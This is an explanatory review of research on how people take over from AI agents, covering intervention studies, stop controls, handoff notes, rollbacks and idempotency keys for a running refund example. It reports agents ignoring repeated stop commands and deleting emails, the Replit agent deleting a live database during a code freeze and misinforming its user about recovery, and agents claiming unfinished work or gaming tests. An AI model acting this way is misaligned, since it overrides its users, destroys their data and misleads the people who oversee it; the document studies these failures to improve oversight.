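An AI agent also compensates for problems as it works. In the refund job, the payment service might have started rejecting requests, so the agent had to send most of them three times. Or the agent might have used an old list of charges because the current one stopped loading. A successor who sees only a list of completed refunds could send each remaining request once and assume it worked, or rely on amounts from the wrong list. The successor also needs to know about the retries and workarounds, which a handoff note could include.

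The comparison has limits. Engineers can calculate a controller's accumulated correction exactly, as a single number, but there is no formula for recovering an agent's workarounds, which may be scattered through a long trace. The refund job is also less urgent, because unsent refunds can wait, while an aircraft starts to roll within seconds when a correction stops. The greater risk with refunds is that a workaround has already caused errors in finished payments, which a smooth takeover won't fix.

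## How well do people take over from AI agents?

Direct evidence on this question is recent and much more limited than the evidence on driving. The two studies that come closest to measuring a takeover from AI date from 2026 and had 20 and 78 participants. One recorded people stepping in while an agent used websites, and the other tested whether beginners could repair a program that AI had largely written for them. There are also surveys and usage data, but most concern programming.

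### When and why people step in

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks on real websites with an agent. Half were standard tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and the participants chose the other half. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o and worked in the participant's browser. It highlighted each click or entry before making it, and the participant could let it continue, pause it or take over.

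The CowCorpus dataset contains 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people. The human share is uncertain, though, because the paper also gives averages of 1.6 human steps per standard task and 0.9 per free-choice task, which would total only about 500 human steps.

Many interventions corrected the agent after it had clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or started repeating itself. People also stepped in when the agent was heading for a result they didn't want. Sometimes it had ignored a stated price limit, and sometimes it was going against a preference they hadn't yet mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. Other interventions got the agent past obstacles such as drop-down menus and captchas. Some people took over before anything had gone wrong, because an earlier attempt had failed and they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

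In the toothpaste case, people finished describing their goal while the agent worked. A supervisor who comes back only after the agent has stopped has missed the chance to do this.

To compare people, Guo and colleagues calculated how often each person intervened, how much of the work they did, how late in the task they acted and how often they returned control. The last measure is

handback rate = interventions after which the agent acted again / all interventions

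Someone who steps in five times and lets the agent continue after four of those interventions scores 0.8. The measure can mislead because it counts an intervention that completes the task as a failure to hand back, even though no work was left. It also counts a handback as soon as the agent takes one more step, even a wrong one.

An algorithm then sorted the 20 people into four groups:

| Style | When they stepped in | What they did with control |
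|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | Left it with the agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier in the task | Consistently returned it |
| Hands-on | Often, and relatively late | Alternated with the agent |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | Tended to keep it and finish the task |

The researcher chooses how many groups the algorithm produces, and there were only 20 people, so the groups are descriptions rather than established types. The Takeover group did what the refund supervisor would have to do, but under much easier conditions. A standard task averaged 117 seconds, with the person in control for 24 of them, and people could watch every step. The four measures record who was in control, but not whether the task ended correctly.

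### Can an agent predict when people will step in?

Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, before each step, whether the person would intervene, so that an agent could ask for help when intervention was likely. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4%. These figures are percentage-point gains over the untrained versions of the same models, which did far worse than a rule that always predicted "no intervention."

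People intervened at 37 of the 251 test steps, so always predicting no intervention would be right 85.3% of the time. The best trained model was right equally often. Its published precision and recall imply that it correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. On the team's timing score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes early false alarms, it got 0.303, while Claude 4 Sonnet got 0.293 without special training.

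People still liked an agent that used one of the smaller trained models to decide when to ask. Sixteen people rated it on six questions, such as whether they felt in control and whether it saved them time. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of the original agent. Only four of the 16 had used the original, so the comparison is mostly between different people at different times. The ratings also measure satisfaction, and people might be pleased with an agent that interrupts them less even if it lets more errors through.

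### How often people interrupt a coding agent

Usage data cover far more people, but in less detail. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Experienced users also let the agent act without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to have shifted from approving each step to watching for problems. But they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and the product's default settings steered new users toward approving every action. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, and that this shift may be slower in fields where checking work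 takes as much expertise as doing it.

Only about one in seven of these interruptions clearly led to the user doing the work. In 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the code, and in another 7% they had received enough help to continue alone. Many of these users may have planned from the start to take over. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and the agent stayed in control of the steps. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

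The interrupted work was also short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Agents can now finish much longer tasks, so these figures may understate how much work a person has to catch up on.

### What people fail to notice

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of how often people notice a dangerous step. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked on code with an agent that asked permission before running commands. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

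The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. The company also published the result to promote an automatic check that replaces these requests. The decline during a session resembles the one in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, but careless testers may also have got through more requests, which could explain part of the decline.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of requests to run something but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. They may read plans more carefully than single steps, or more of the plans may have been unsuitable. The rejection rates don't measure how often people noticed a problem.

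In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied which failures people expect to be hard to notice. They first used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts, many from forums about coding agents, and found 4,367 in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. Of the 23 types of failure, the most often reported was an agent that kept running without making progress, at 15.4% of these posts. In 10.3%, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. People post about what annoys or surprises them, so these shares don't show how often each failure happens.

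Next, 73 experienced users each rated five written scenarios of these failures. They tended to expect failures that seemed more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). They rated bypassing a security control, taking an important action without asking, and reporting work that never happened as both relatively serious and hard to notice.

These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nearly half of the 365 came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. Those who had experienced it thought it was easier to notice, but that is partly circular, because people can't report a failure they never noticed. Participants' memory was also unreliable. Before seeing the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of this kind, although every type had happened to at least one of them.

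### Starting again or redirecting the agent

Mittal and colleagues also asked what people did, or would do, about each failure. One participant looked through all the agent's changes, discarded them and made the intended fix by hand. Another stopped the agent, kept its oversized change out of the project and gave it new directions. Neither tried to continue from where the agent stopped.

Starting again is easy in software, because developers keep earlier versions of their files. The refund supervisor can't discard 260 payments.

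For the longer term, people who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing the agent's instructions (36% of their measures). They tended to restrict its permissions if it had overstepped its authority. If it had misreported something or gamed a test, they tended to check its work by hand.

How well a person can redirect an agent depends on what they know. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. So unlike the refund supervisor, they had kept most of the plan layer.

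Some sessions ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or repeated attempts at the same thing. Of these troubled sessions, 15% of experts' and 4% of novices' ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests. About 80% of experts' and 60% of novices' ended in at least partial success. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

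"Expert" here means someone who knows the subject of the task, such as an accountant who can state exactly which rules a script must enforce. Across all sessions, people in software jobs had verified success only slightly more often than others (30% versus 26%), so a supervisor who understands refunds might redirect an agent well even if they can't program.

The link with expertise may be weaker than it looks. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than Claude correcting the user. A user could therefore look like a novice because the session was going badly. The figures are also of little use for judging cases in which the agent can't continue and someone has to finish by hand.

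### Repairing what the AI wrote

Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested that case with beginners. The 78 participants, students and recent graduates of coding bootcamps, knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a library for building web interfaces. They had 90 minutes to build a program for choosing courses. A third worked by hand. Another third could have Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write code and insert it with one click. The rest had the same AI with an "explanation gate."

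The gate blocked AI-written code until the participant had explained in writing how it worked. A second model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and accepted scores of 3 or higher. To score a 3, the participant had to explain why the code worked as well as what it did. If the score was lower, GPT-4o asked guiding questions and the participant tried again. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average. Most of the rejected explanations repeated the request or the names in the code without explaining why the code worked.

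Sankaranarayanan then turned off the AI for everyone and put the same fault into each program. The program no longer waited for the server to confirm that it had saved a course, and no longer corrected the screen if saving failed. A course could therefore appear on the schedule, then vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it by hand.

| Group (26 people each) | Average building time | Requirements met | Repaired the fault |
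|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88 min | 42% | 18 (69%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 48 min | 100% | 6 (23%) |
| AI with explanation gate | 65 min | 100% | 16 (62%) |

Of the 26 people with unrestricted AI, 20 failed (77%), compared with 10 of those with the gate. The groups are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain (a rough 95% confidence interval of 14 to 63 percentage points), but it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The gate added about 16 minutes to the building time, but people who used it still finished much sooner than those working by hand.

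The test may have favored the gate, because the gate's standard question was how the code handled updates to the program's state (the information a program keeps while it runs), and the fault was in that part of the code. Among the gated participants who fixed the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. The gate might have helped less with a fault elsewhere, such as in the rule against overlapping courses. Sankaranarayanan also acknowledges that being slowed down may have helped by itself, regardless of what people had to explain.

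The manual group's result is hard to compare with the others because its participants had met fewer than half of the requirements. They probably had less code to search, and some may never have had a working version of the part that broke. Still, they had written their code themselves, and most could repair it.

The six people who succeeded with unrestricted AI had asked it for an explanation 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. This matches Shen and Tamkin's trial, with the same caveat that people chose whether to ask.

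The experiment's only author also designed the gate, and the experiment covered one task in one session with a model from 2024. The participants were beginners, and Sankaranarayanan notes that experienced programmers might gain nothing from the gate. The participants also knew what the symptom was, so the result doesn't show whether they would have noticed it themselves.

### Taking over code that someone else made with AI

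*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with an AI assistant is harder for a different developer to extend. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first stage, people added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Borg and colleagues then randomly gave each of a new set of developers one of the resulting versions to extend without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code didn't differ significantly in speed or code quality from those who received code written without AI.

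The two results can both be right, because Sankaranarayanan tested people on their own programs, while Borg and colleagues tested people who were new to the code. People usually understand code better if they wrote it themselves. Writing with AI may take away that advantage without making the code harder for a newcomer to read.

Other differences may matter too. Professionals are more used to reading unfamiliar code than beginners. Extending a working program is a different job from finding a hidden fault. Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so the original developers had probably read and shaped more of the code than an agent's supervisor does now.

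If this explanation is right, a supervisor who takes over from an agent is roughly in the position of a developer who inherits a colleague's code. Developers do this routinely, but it is slower than continuing their own work, and the supervisor may not have planned time for it.

### Which conditions for takeover remain untested?

Each of these studies tests only part of what a successful takeover requires:

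| Condition | Closest evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor notices the failure | Anthropic's test with a dangerous command; ratings collected by Mittal and colleagues | Errors in work the agent has already finished |
| The agent stops | No direct test | Actions still in progress |
| The successor understands the state of the work | Sankaranarayanan; Borg and colleagues | Long traces, and effects outside the files |
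| The supervisor has the skill | Sankaranarayanan, for beginners | Experts finishing an agent's work by hand |
| The supervisor has access and tools | No direct test | People with fewer tools or permissions than the agent |

Unlike the refund supervisor, participants in these experiments could count on the AI stopping and on having the access they needed to take over. Guo and colleagues' participants could pause the agent before it acted, and Sankaranarayanan switched the AI off. In both studies, people worked in the same browser or code editor as the AI, so they could do by hand whatever it had done.

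The largest gap in this research is how well experts take over long tasks. Guo and colleagues' tasks took about two minutes, and Sankaranarayanan's participants were beginners who had spent at most 90 minutes on their programs. Borg and colleagues tested professionals, but had them add to a feature that someone had already completed, so nothing had failed. None of these studies gave experts a day's worth of an agent's unfinished work containing an early mistake, then measured whether they could finish it correctly or would have done better to start again.

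## How should an agent stop and hand over?

In the experiments on taking over from AI, people could rely on the agent to stop. In ordinary use, something has to detect that the job is going wrong, warn the supervisor, stop the agent and leave the work in a state that a successor can continue from. The refund agent stopped but left two payments unconfirmed, and nothing warned the supervisor about the 12 wrong amounts.

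### What should trigger a handover?

Repetition is the simplest trigger, because software can detect it without understanding the task. It catches an agent stuck in a loop but misses errors that happen only once. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write blocks of code to operate simulated apps, such as an online shop. If a block fails partway, its earlier actions have already taken effect, and the agent often rewrites the block and repeats them. When a rule flagged repeated actions, 91% of its alarms were correct, and it found 75% of the duplications. But it found only 41% of all the harm, because it couldn't recognize a wrong order or a deletion that happened for the first time. The 12 wrong refunds are errors of this kind.

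A check on results can catch them. The refund software could compare each payment with the customer's two charges and stop at the first mismatch, as long as it didn't get the charges from the same faulty source as the agent. When nobody can write an exact check, another model can judge the work during the task. The auditing model in *AgentForesight* (2026) raised false alarms on only 4 of 169 runs that ended safely. In one, an agent checking a math answer called the answer wrong, then corrected itself at the next step. Waiting one more step would have avoided that alarm, but would also delay the response to real errors.

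An agent's stated confidence is a poor early warning of failure. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer hard research questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. They measured how often a randomly chosen successful run had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored 0.85 at the end of a run but no more than 0.60 halfway through. The agents often switched to another line of search, so their confidence halfway through was often about one they later abandoned. *BAGEN* (2026) similarly reports that, on tasks they eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget.

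Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final confidence rating and starting again if it is low. This makes sense for research, where a second search takes only time and computing. It is a bad rule for refunds, because the first attempt has already moved money.

A person can interrupt an agent for reasons that no built-in check covers, such as a change of mind, but only if they are watching. Guo and colleagues tried to predict these interruptions and did no better than assuming there would be none. The agent may also stick to its plan after an interruption. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users added to, revised or withdrew a request while an agent was using a website, and even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions.

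### False alarms and late warnings

How much evidence to wait for depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the job is failing, *L* the loss that stopping now would prevent, and *c* the cost of stopping a job that was going well. Stopping is worthwhile on average if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

If an unnecessary stop costs $10 of the supervisor's time and a justified one prevents $190 of wrong refunds, the agent should stop once the probability of failure passes 5%. If a justified stop would prevent only $10 of wrong refunds, the threshold rises to 50%.

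Waiting usually improves the evidence that a run is failing. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) found that only a small fraction of the turns in a failed run provide much evidence of the failure, and that they tend to come late. It also suggests that early alarms may be better for safety-critical systems, while avoiding false alarms may matter more for a busy support service.

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 jobs fail and a monitor catches 16 of them. With the 2.4% false alarm rate from *AgentForesight*, it would also interrupt about 23 of the other 980 jobs. A supervisor who finds that most alarms are false may stop reading them carefully.

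An agent can use different stopping thresholds for different actions. Looking up charges does no damage, so the agent can keep doing it while evidence of trouble builds up. Sending a payment is hard to reverse, so the agent should hold one back on less evidence.

### Warning the supervisor

A self-driving car has to keep driving while it warns its driver, so the driver's time budget matters a lot. The refund agent can stop before it sends a warning. An agent that keeps a website running is more like the car, because it may have to continue with actions that keep the site stable, such as sending visitors to a backup server, until someone responds.

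The warning also has to include the reason, which no message gave the crew of flight 447.

### What does "stop" mean?

Feng and colleagues left open what should happen to an action that is in progress when the user interrupts. There are at least three possibilities, and each can go wrong:

| Meaning of "stop" | What the refund agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abort at once | Breaks off, even while waiting for a confirmation | Nobody knows whether the last payment went through |
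| Finish the current step | Completes the payment and logs it | The payment may be the mistake the supervisor wanted to prevent |
| Go on to a safe point | Finishes the current batch and checks the log | If the rule is wrong, the whole batch is wrong |

An agent that is stopped while making a payment should cancel the request if it hasn't sent it yet. If it has, aborting won't recall the request, so the agent should wait a limited time for confirmation and, if none arrives, record the payment as unconfirmed. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding agent that makes a similar distinction. If the user interrupts before an action starts, the agent skips the action and records it as canceled. It has separate rules for actions already running.

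Continuing to a safe point before stopping makes sense when a half-finished job would be worse than a finished one or none at all. For example, an agent moving customer records between two databases might have deleted them from the first but not yet saved them in the second. The supervisor then needs the agent to complete that transfer but not begin another.

A stop must also cover more than the current action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), about the software that runs an agent's tools, requires that no tool starts after a stop and that any helper agents stop too. The software must also withdraw open approval requests, or someone who clicks "Allow" on an old one will trigger the action. It must also accurately report to the model what happened. If it reports a request closed by the stop as a refusal, the refund agent could later skip a customer nobody meant to exclude.

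*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, describes a safe interruption as one in which the agent stops changing things, holds or cancels queued work, saves a checkpoint, reports its status and waits for explicit permission to resume. For the refund job, a safe state also requires a log that marks every customer as paid, unpaid or unconfirmed.

### When the stop does not hold

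A stop control may not stop everything an agent is doing. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six software frameworks for building agents. Five could pause an agent for approval before it acted, but in all five the pause held up only the action that needed approval. Other actions the agent had started in parallel went ahead. For example, an agent could ask for approval of a large refund while emailing the customer that the money was on its way, and rejecting the refund would not recall the email.

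Khan also found actions that took effect after the user had canceled the run, and others that ran twice when a paused run resumed. The approval problem arises only if the agent plans both actions at once. It occurred in 215 of 1,200 test runs with live models, but in more natural customer-service tasks the models made changes one at a time. The software in *Sema Code* runs actions one at a time whenever a group of them includes a change, which should prevent the approval problem.

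Some agents ignore the person altogether. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In 42 of the incidents, someone recognized the problem, but attempts to stop the agent or hand over to a person did not restore human control. In one, a Meta employee watched an agent delete her email and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. She had to end the process on her computer, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

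Users who regained control generally did so through something other than the interface they used to direct the agent, such as a second device or an administrator. When a smart speaker played loud music at 2 a.m. in an empty apartment, police went in and unplugged it. Wang and colleagues explain that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning, with steps ranging from slowing the agent down to shutting it off. In the refund job, the shop could withdraw the agent's access to the payment service, which would block new payments even if the agent tried to make them.

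In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. These counts come from public reports, so they don't measure how often agents fail, and severe cases are probably overrepresented. Still, the incidents show that a stop button can't be the only protection against fast, destructive actions.

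### Restarting without paying twice

Suppose the refund agent has stopped and the supervisor wants a second agent to finish the job. If the second agent restarted all 400 refunds, it would pay at least 260 customers again, and 262 if both unconfirmed payments went through. Restarting only the 140 that the log doesn't record as done would repeat at most 2 payments.

A unique key for each refund prevents both problems. The software attaches a key, such as the number of the duplicate charge, to each request, and the payment service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and sends no money. The supervisor could then rerun all 400 refunds, and the service would pay only the customers it had not yet paid. This works only if the first agent used the same keys and the service still stores them.

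The keys would not correct the 12 wrong amounts. The service would treat a new request with an old key as a repeat or report a conflict, so each correcting payment needs its own key.

Without such protection, agents often do damage when they resume half-finished work. Trofimov and Novikov examined 143 cases in which some of an agent's actions had taken effect before its code failed. They estimate that the agent's recovery did harm in 24.6% of such cases (95% confidence interval 15.6 to 34.4%). In two-thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent repeated something already done, and in the rest it deleted data or made a new mistake. Most of the models were old or small, so today's best agents may do better.

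The model should not choose the keys itself. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, Trofimov and Novikov found harm in 6 cases without keys, 5 with keys, and 7 when they also blocked actions that bypassed the key system. The model kept giving the same operation a new key, so the keys could not be used to recognize repeats.

Building the key from the content of the request works better but can block legitimate actions. It could have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases it would also have matched actions the task required, such as putting a product back in the cart after the shop rejected an order. A key made from the customer's name and the amount could likewise block a legitimate refund, because a customer may be owed two refunds of $20. A key made from the charge number is safer, since each duplicate charge needs exactly one refund.

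Payment systems don't always require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout system whose ordinary web interface requires a key for every change, but whose interface for AI tools accepts requests without one.

Keys also don't show whether an action went through. In the experiments in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), stable keys combined with checks by the receiving system prevented repeated actions, but uncertain outcomes stayed uncertain until the software queried that system. Without keys, the supervisor still has to check the 2 unconfirmed refunds with the payment service. *KedgeFlow* (2026) points out that effects can arrive late, so a payment that doesn't appear yet may still go through.

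### What can be undone?

A checkpoint is a saved state of the work, and a rollback returns the work to that state. Replit makes an agent that builds apps from plain-language instructions. According to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the agent's checkpoints include the project's files and settings, the conversation with the agent, and the contents of the database.

A rollback can restore only what the checkpoint covers. Suppose the refund software saved a checkpoint after refund 200. Rolling back would erase the log entries for the next 60 refunds, but those customers would still have the money. An agent that continued from the checkpoint would pay them again unless the payment service recognized the keys.

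*Resume Means Resume* (2026) reproduced this problem in existing software. After a later step failed, restoring the latest checkpoint reran a completed step. The software's own count looked correct, and the repetition appeared only in a separate record of outside effects.

Effects outside the checkpoint need compensating actions, such as a second payment to a customer who received too little. A customer who received too much may refuse to return the difference or let the shop deduct it from a later order. Even a successful correction leaves traces, such as a confusing bank statement or an annoyed customer.

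Some actions can't be reversed by any of these methods. A rollback can't make someone forget a message or retrieve private data that a stranger has copied. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while exploring a gym's booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent could not restore the member's place. Another agent, while clearing a project's temporary files, deleted an entire drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

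Wang and colleagues conclude that developers have to build in undo beforehand, because whether an action can be reversed depends on what it leaves intact. A delete command can move files to a bin, and a company can keep backups that the agent has no permission to touch. The shop could also hold each refund for an hour before sending it, which would make the last hour's mistakes easy to cancel.

### The Replit database

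In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which according to SaaStr held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent had also changed code during a freeze, despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

Lemkin then received false information about recovery. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible and that every version of the database was gone. He later wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes as covered by a rollback.

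SaaStr's account calls the agent's claim deceptive, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, which alone could explain a confident wrong answer. Fortune reports that Lemkin considered both explanations. Either way, someone taking over should check the recovery options in the service's documentation or with its staff, because the agent that caused the damage may not know them.

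Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. In a July 20 post reported by NDTV, he said the company was separating test databases from live ones and that users could restore a backup with one click. The company also worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a true code freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, users can restore a live database to an earlier point within the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan.

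### Can an agent repair its own damage?

If the original agent still works, the supervisor could ask it to clean up. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 judgments in which people compared two plans for dealing with harm an agent had caused. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to more thorough or long-term ones.

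But they often disagreed about individual cases. Two people judged each of 130 pairs of plans, and their agreement scored 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A repair that satisfies one supervisor may therefore not satisfy another.

Li and colleagues then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has to recover from harm on a computer. In one, the agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 either attempted the repair directly or wrote ten plans, from which a second model chose one. People compared the results, and the researchers converted their choices into chess-style ratings. Using a second model trained on the 1,130 judgments raised the rating by 120 points, which means people would prefer the resulting repair to Sonnet 4.5's direct attempt about 67% of the time. Using one that followed written criteria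 raised the rating by 75 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 61%.

These scores measure which repair people preferred, not how much of the harm each one removed. The study also assumed that someone had already detected the harm, which is the hard part with the 12 wrong refunds. The quick fixes that people prefer may also leave the cause in place. Sending 12 correcting payments is quick and targeted, but it doesn't show why the amounts were wrong or whether the next job will repeat the error.

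### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state." High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, so a refund agent probably doesn't qualify.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the requirement leaves hard questions open, such as who may stop the system, what counts as a safe state, and who is responsible if nobody acts in time. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other AI governance documents. Seven had binding requirements on stopping, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

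Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop was possible in principle, the technical means were usually missing in incidents involving agents, and legal authority was usually missing in cases of economic or informational harm. If that classification is right, a legal duty to provide a stop will help with agents only if developers can build one that works.

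The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others.

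## What must an agent show the person who takes over?

An agent can stop safely and still leave work that nobody else understands. The refund supervisor has a log of 260 payments and two open requests, but no explanation of how the agent chose the amounts. To continue, they have to rediscover things the agent had already found. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much different kinds of records reduce this repeated work, which they call handoff debt.

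### What a record saves the successor

The researchers had a mid-sized model, Qwen3.6-27B, work on 75 real software problems that would each take a person 15 minutes to 4 hours. They interrupted it at up to three points in each run: after its first change to the program's source code, after the next test result, and after its first change following a failed test. All 75 runs reached the first two points but only 31 reached the third, for a total of 181 interruptions.

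At each one, they froze the files and gave them to a successor along with the original task. Some successors received only this. Others also received the full trace, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test results, remaining doubts and the recommended next action. Every successor was told to check the previous agent's claims before relying on them.

The table gives the median number of events (a model's action or a tool's output) that each successor needed, and the share of problems solved.

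| Record | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files alone | 99 events, 46% solved | 49 events, 43% solved | 175 events, 34% solved |
| Full trace | 41 events, 52% solved | 21 events, 49% solved | 73 events, 49% solved |
| Summary notes | 53 events, 51% solved | 33 events, 44% solved | 123 events, 44% solved |
| Structured notes | 55 events, 51% solved | 39 events, 44% solved | 125 events, 45% solved |

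Each of the three records saved the successor work, cutting the median number of events by 20 to 59% and the amount of text to process by 42 to 63%. The savings also appeared when Gemma or Devstral had started the task. These figures exclude the work of writing the notes.

The gains in problems solved were smaller. The full trace helped all three successors, but the notes clearly helped only Devstral. KC and Budathoki did not adjust for multiple comparisons, so the trace's modest gains for Qwen (p = 0.035) and Gemma (p = 0.029) are also uncertain.

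In 61 of the interruptions included in these solved rates, the files already contained a working fix, and the successor only had to leave it in place. Successors who had only the files broke 5 to 23% of these fixes, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 8% when they also had a record. Someone who doesn't know that work is finished may do it again, which in the refund job would mean paying a customer twice.

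In another 110 cases the work was unfinished. Successors given only the files solved 13.6 to 23.6% of these, and those also given the best record for each model solved 23.6 to 28.2%. Picking the best record after seeing the results makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of notes than with none. Even with the best record, more than 70% of these takeovers failed, though today's strongest agents would probably do better.

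### Why the need is greatest after a failed test

Successors that had only the files needed the most events when they took over after a failed test, with medians of 122 for Qwen, 63 for Gemma and 191 for Devstral. At that point the files contain the previous agent's latest change, but not the test that failed, the error message or the reason for the change. The successor can't tell whether an odd-looking line is a mistake or a deliberate response to an earlier problem. It has to run the tests again and may repeat an approach that has already failed.

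A record helped Devstral most here. It solved 6 of the 31 problems with files alone and 12 with either the trace or the summary. But Gemma's total fell from 12 to 10 with the summary, and there are too few problems to measure either change precisely.

KC and Budathoki looked at individual runs to see how records fail. Some notes described the overall work but left out the exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next change. Some successors adopted the previous agent's mistaken interpretation and went in the wrong direction. Full traces contained so many dead ends that successors spent effort sorting them from useful evidence. In one case, structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while those given the trace or the summary succeeded. In another, only the structured notes led to a solution, because they identified the bug,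 the relevant test and what was still uncertain about the partial fix.

Every successor in this experiment was a model, which matters most for the trace. The trace added about 80,000 characters to what the successor read at the start. A person would need nearly an hour to read that much ordinary prose, and a trace is harder to read. The notes added fewer than 3,000 characters, or about two minutes of reading. The trace's advantage may therefore disappear when the successor is a person. Like models, people would presumably save time by not repeating failed attempts, but nobody has run the experiment with them.

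### Inheriting an error

A record of the agent's work is less useful if the successor doesn't realize that some of that work is wrong. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six agents that operate desktop programs. The researchers collected 619 failed runs and found the step at which each first went wrong. In one run, the agent miscounted a document's ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies. The researchers then restored the computer to its state at that step or up to 25 steps later, which produced 2,250 starting points, each with a single error. Each agent continued from its own failed runs without any warning.

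At any distance from the error, no agent noticed a problem in more than 44.0% of cases, even though any remark that something earlier had gone wrong counted as noticing. No agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even with three attempts at each. The researchers chose tasks that the agents had already failed once, which explains some of the difficulty.

Noticing the error helped only a little. Agents succeeded in 15.6% of the runs in which they noticed it and 12.2% of those in which they didn't. The 44.0% figure is for Claude Opus 4.8 when it resumed five steps after the error, and it completed none of those tasks. Its results come from only 139 takeovers across six distances, so each percentage is imprecise.

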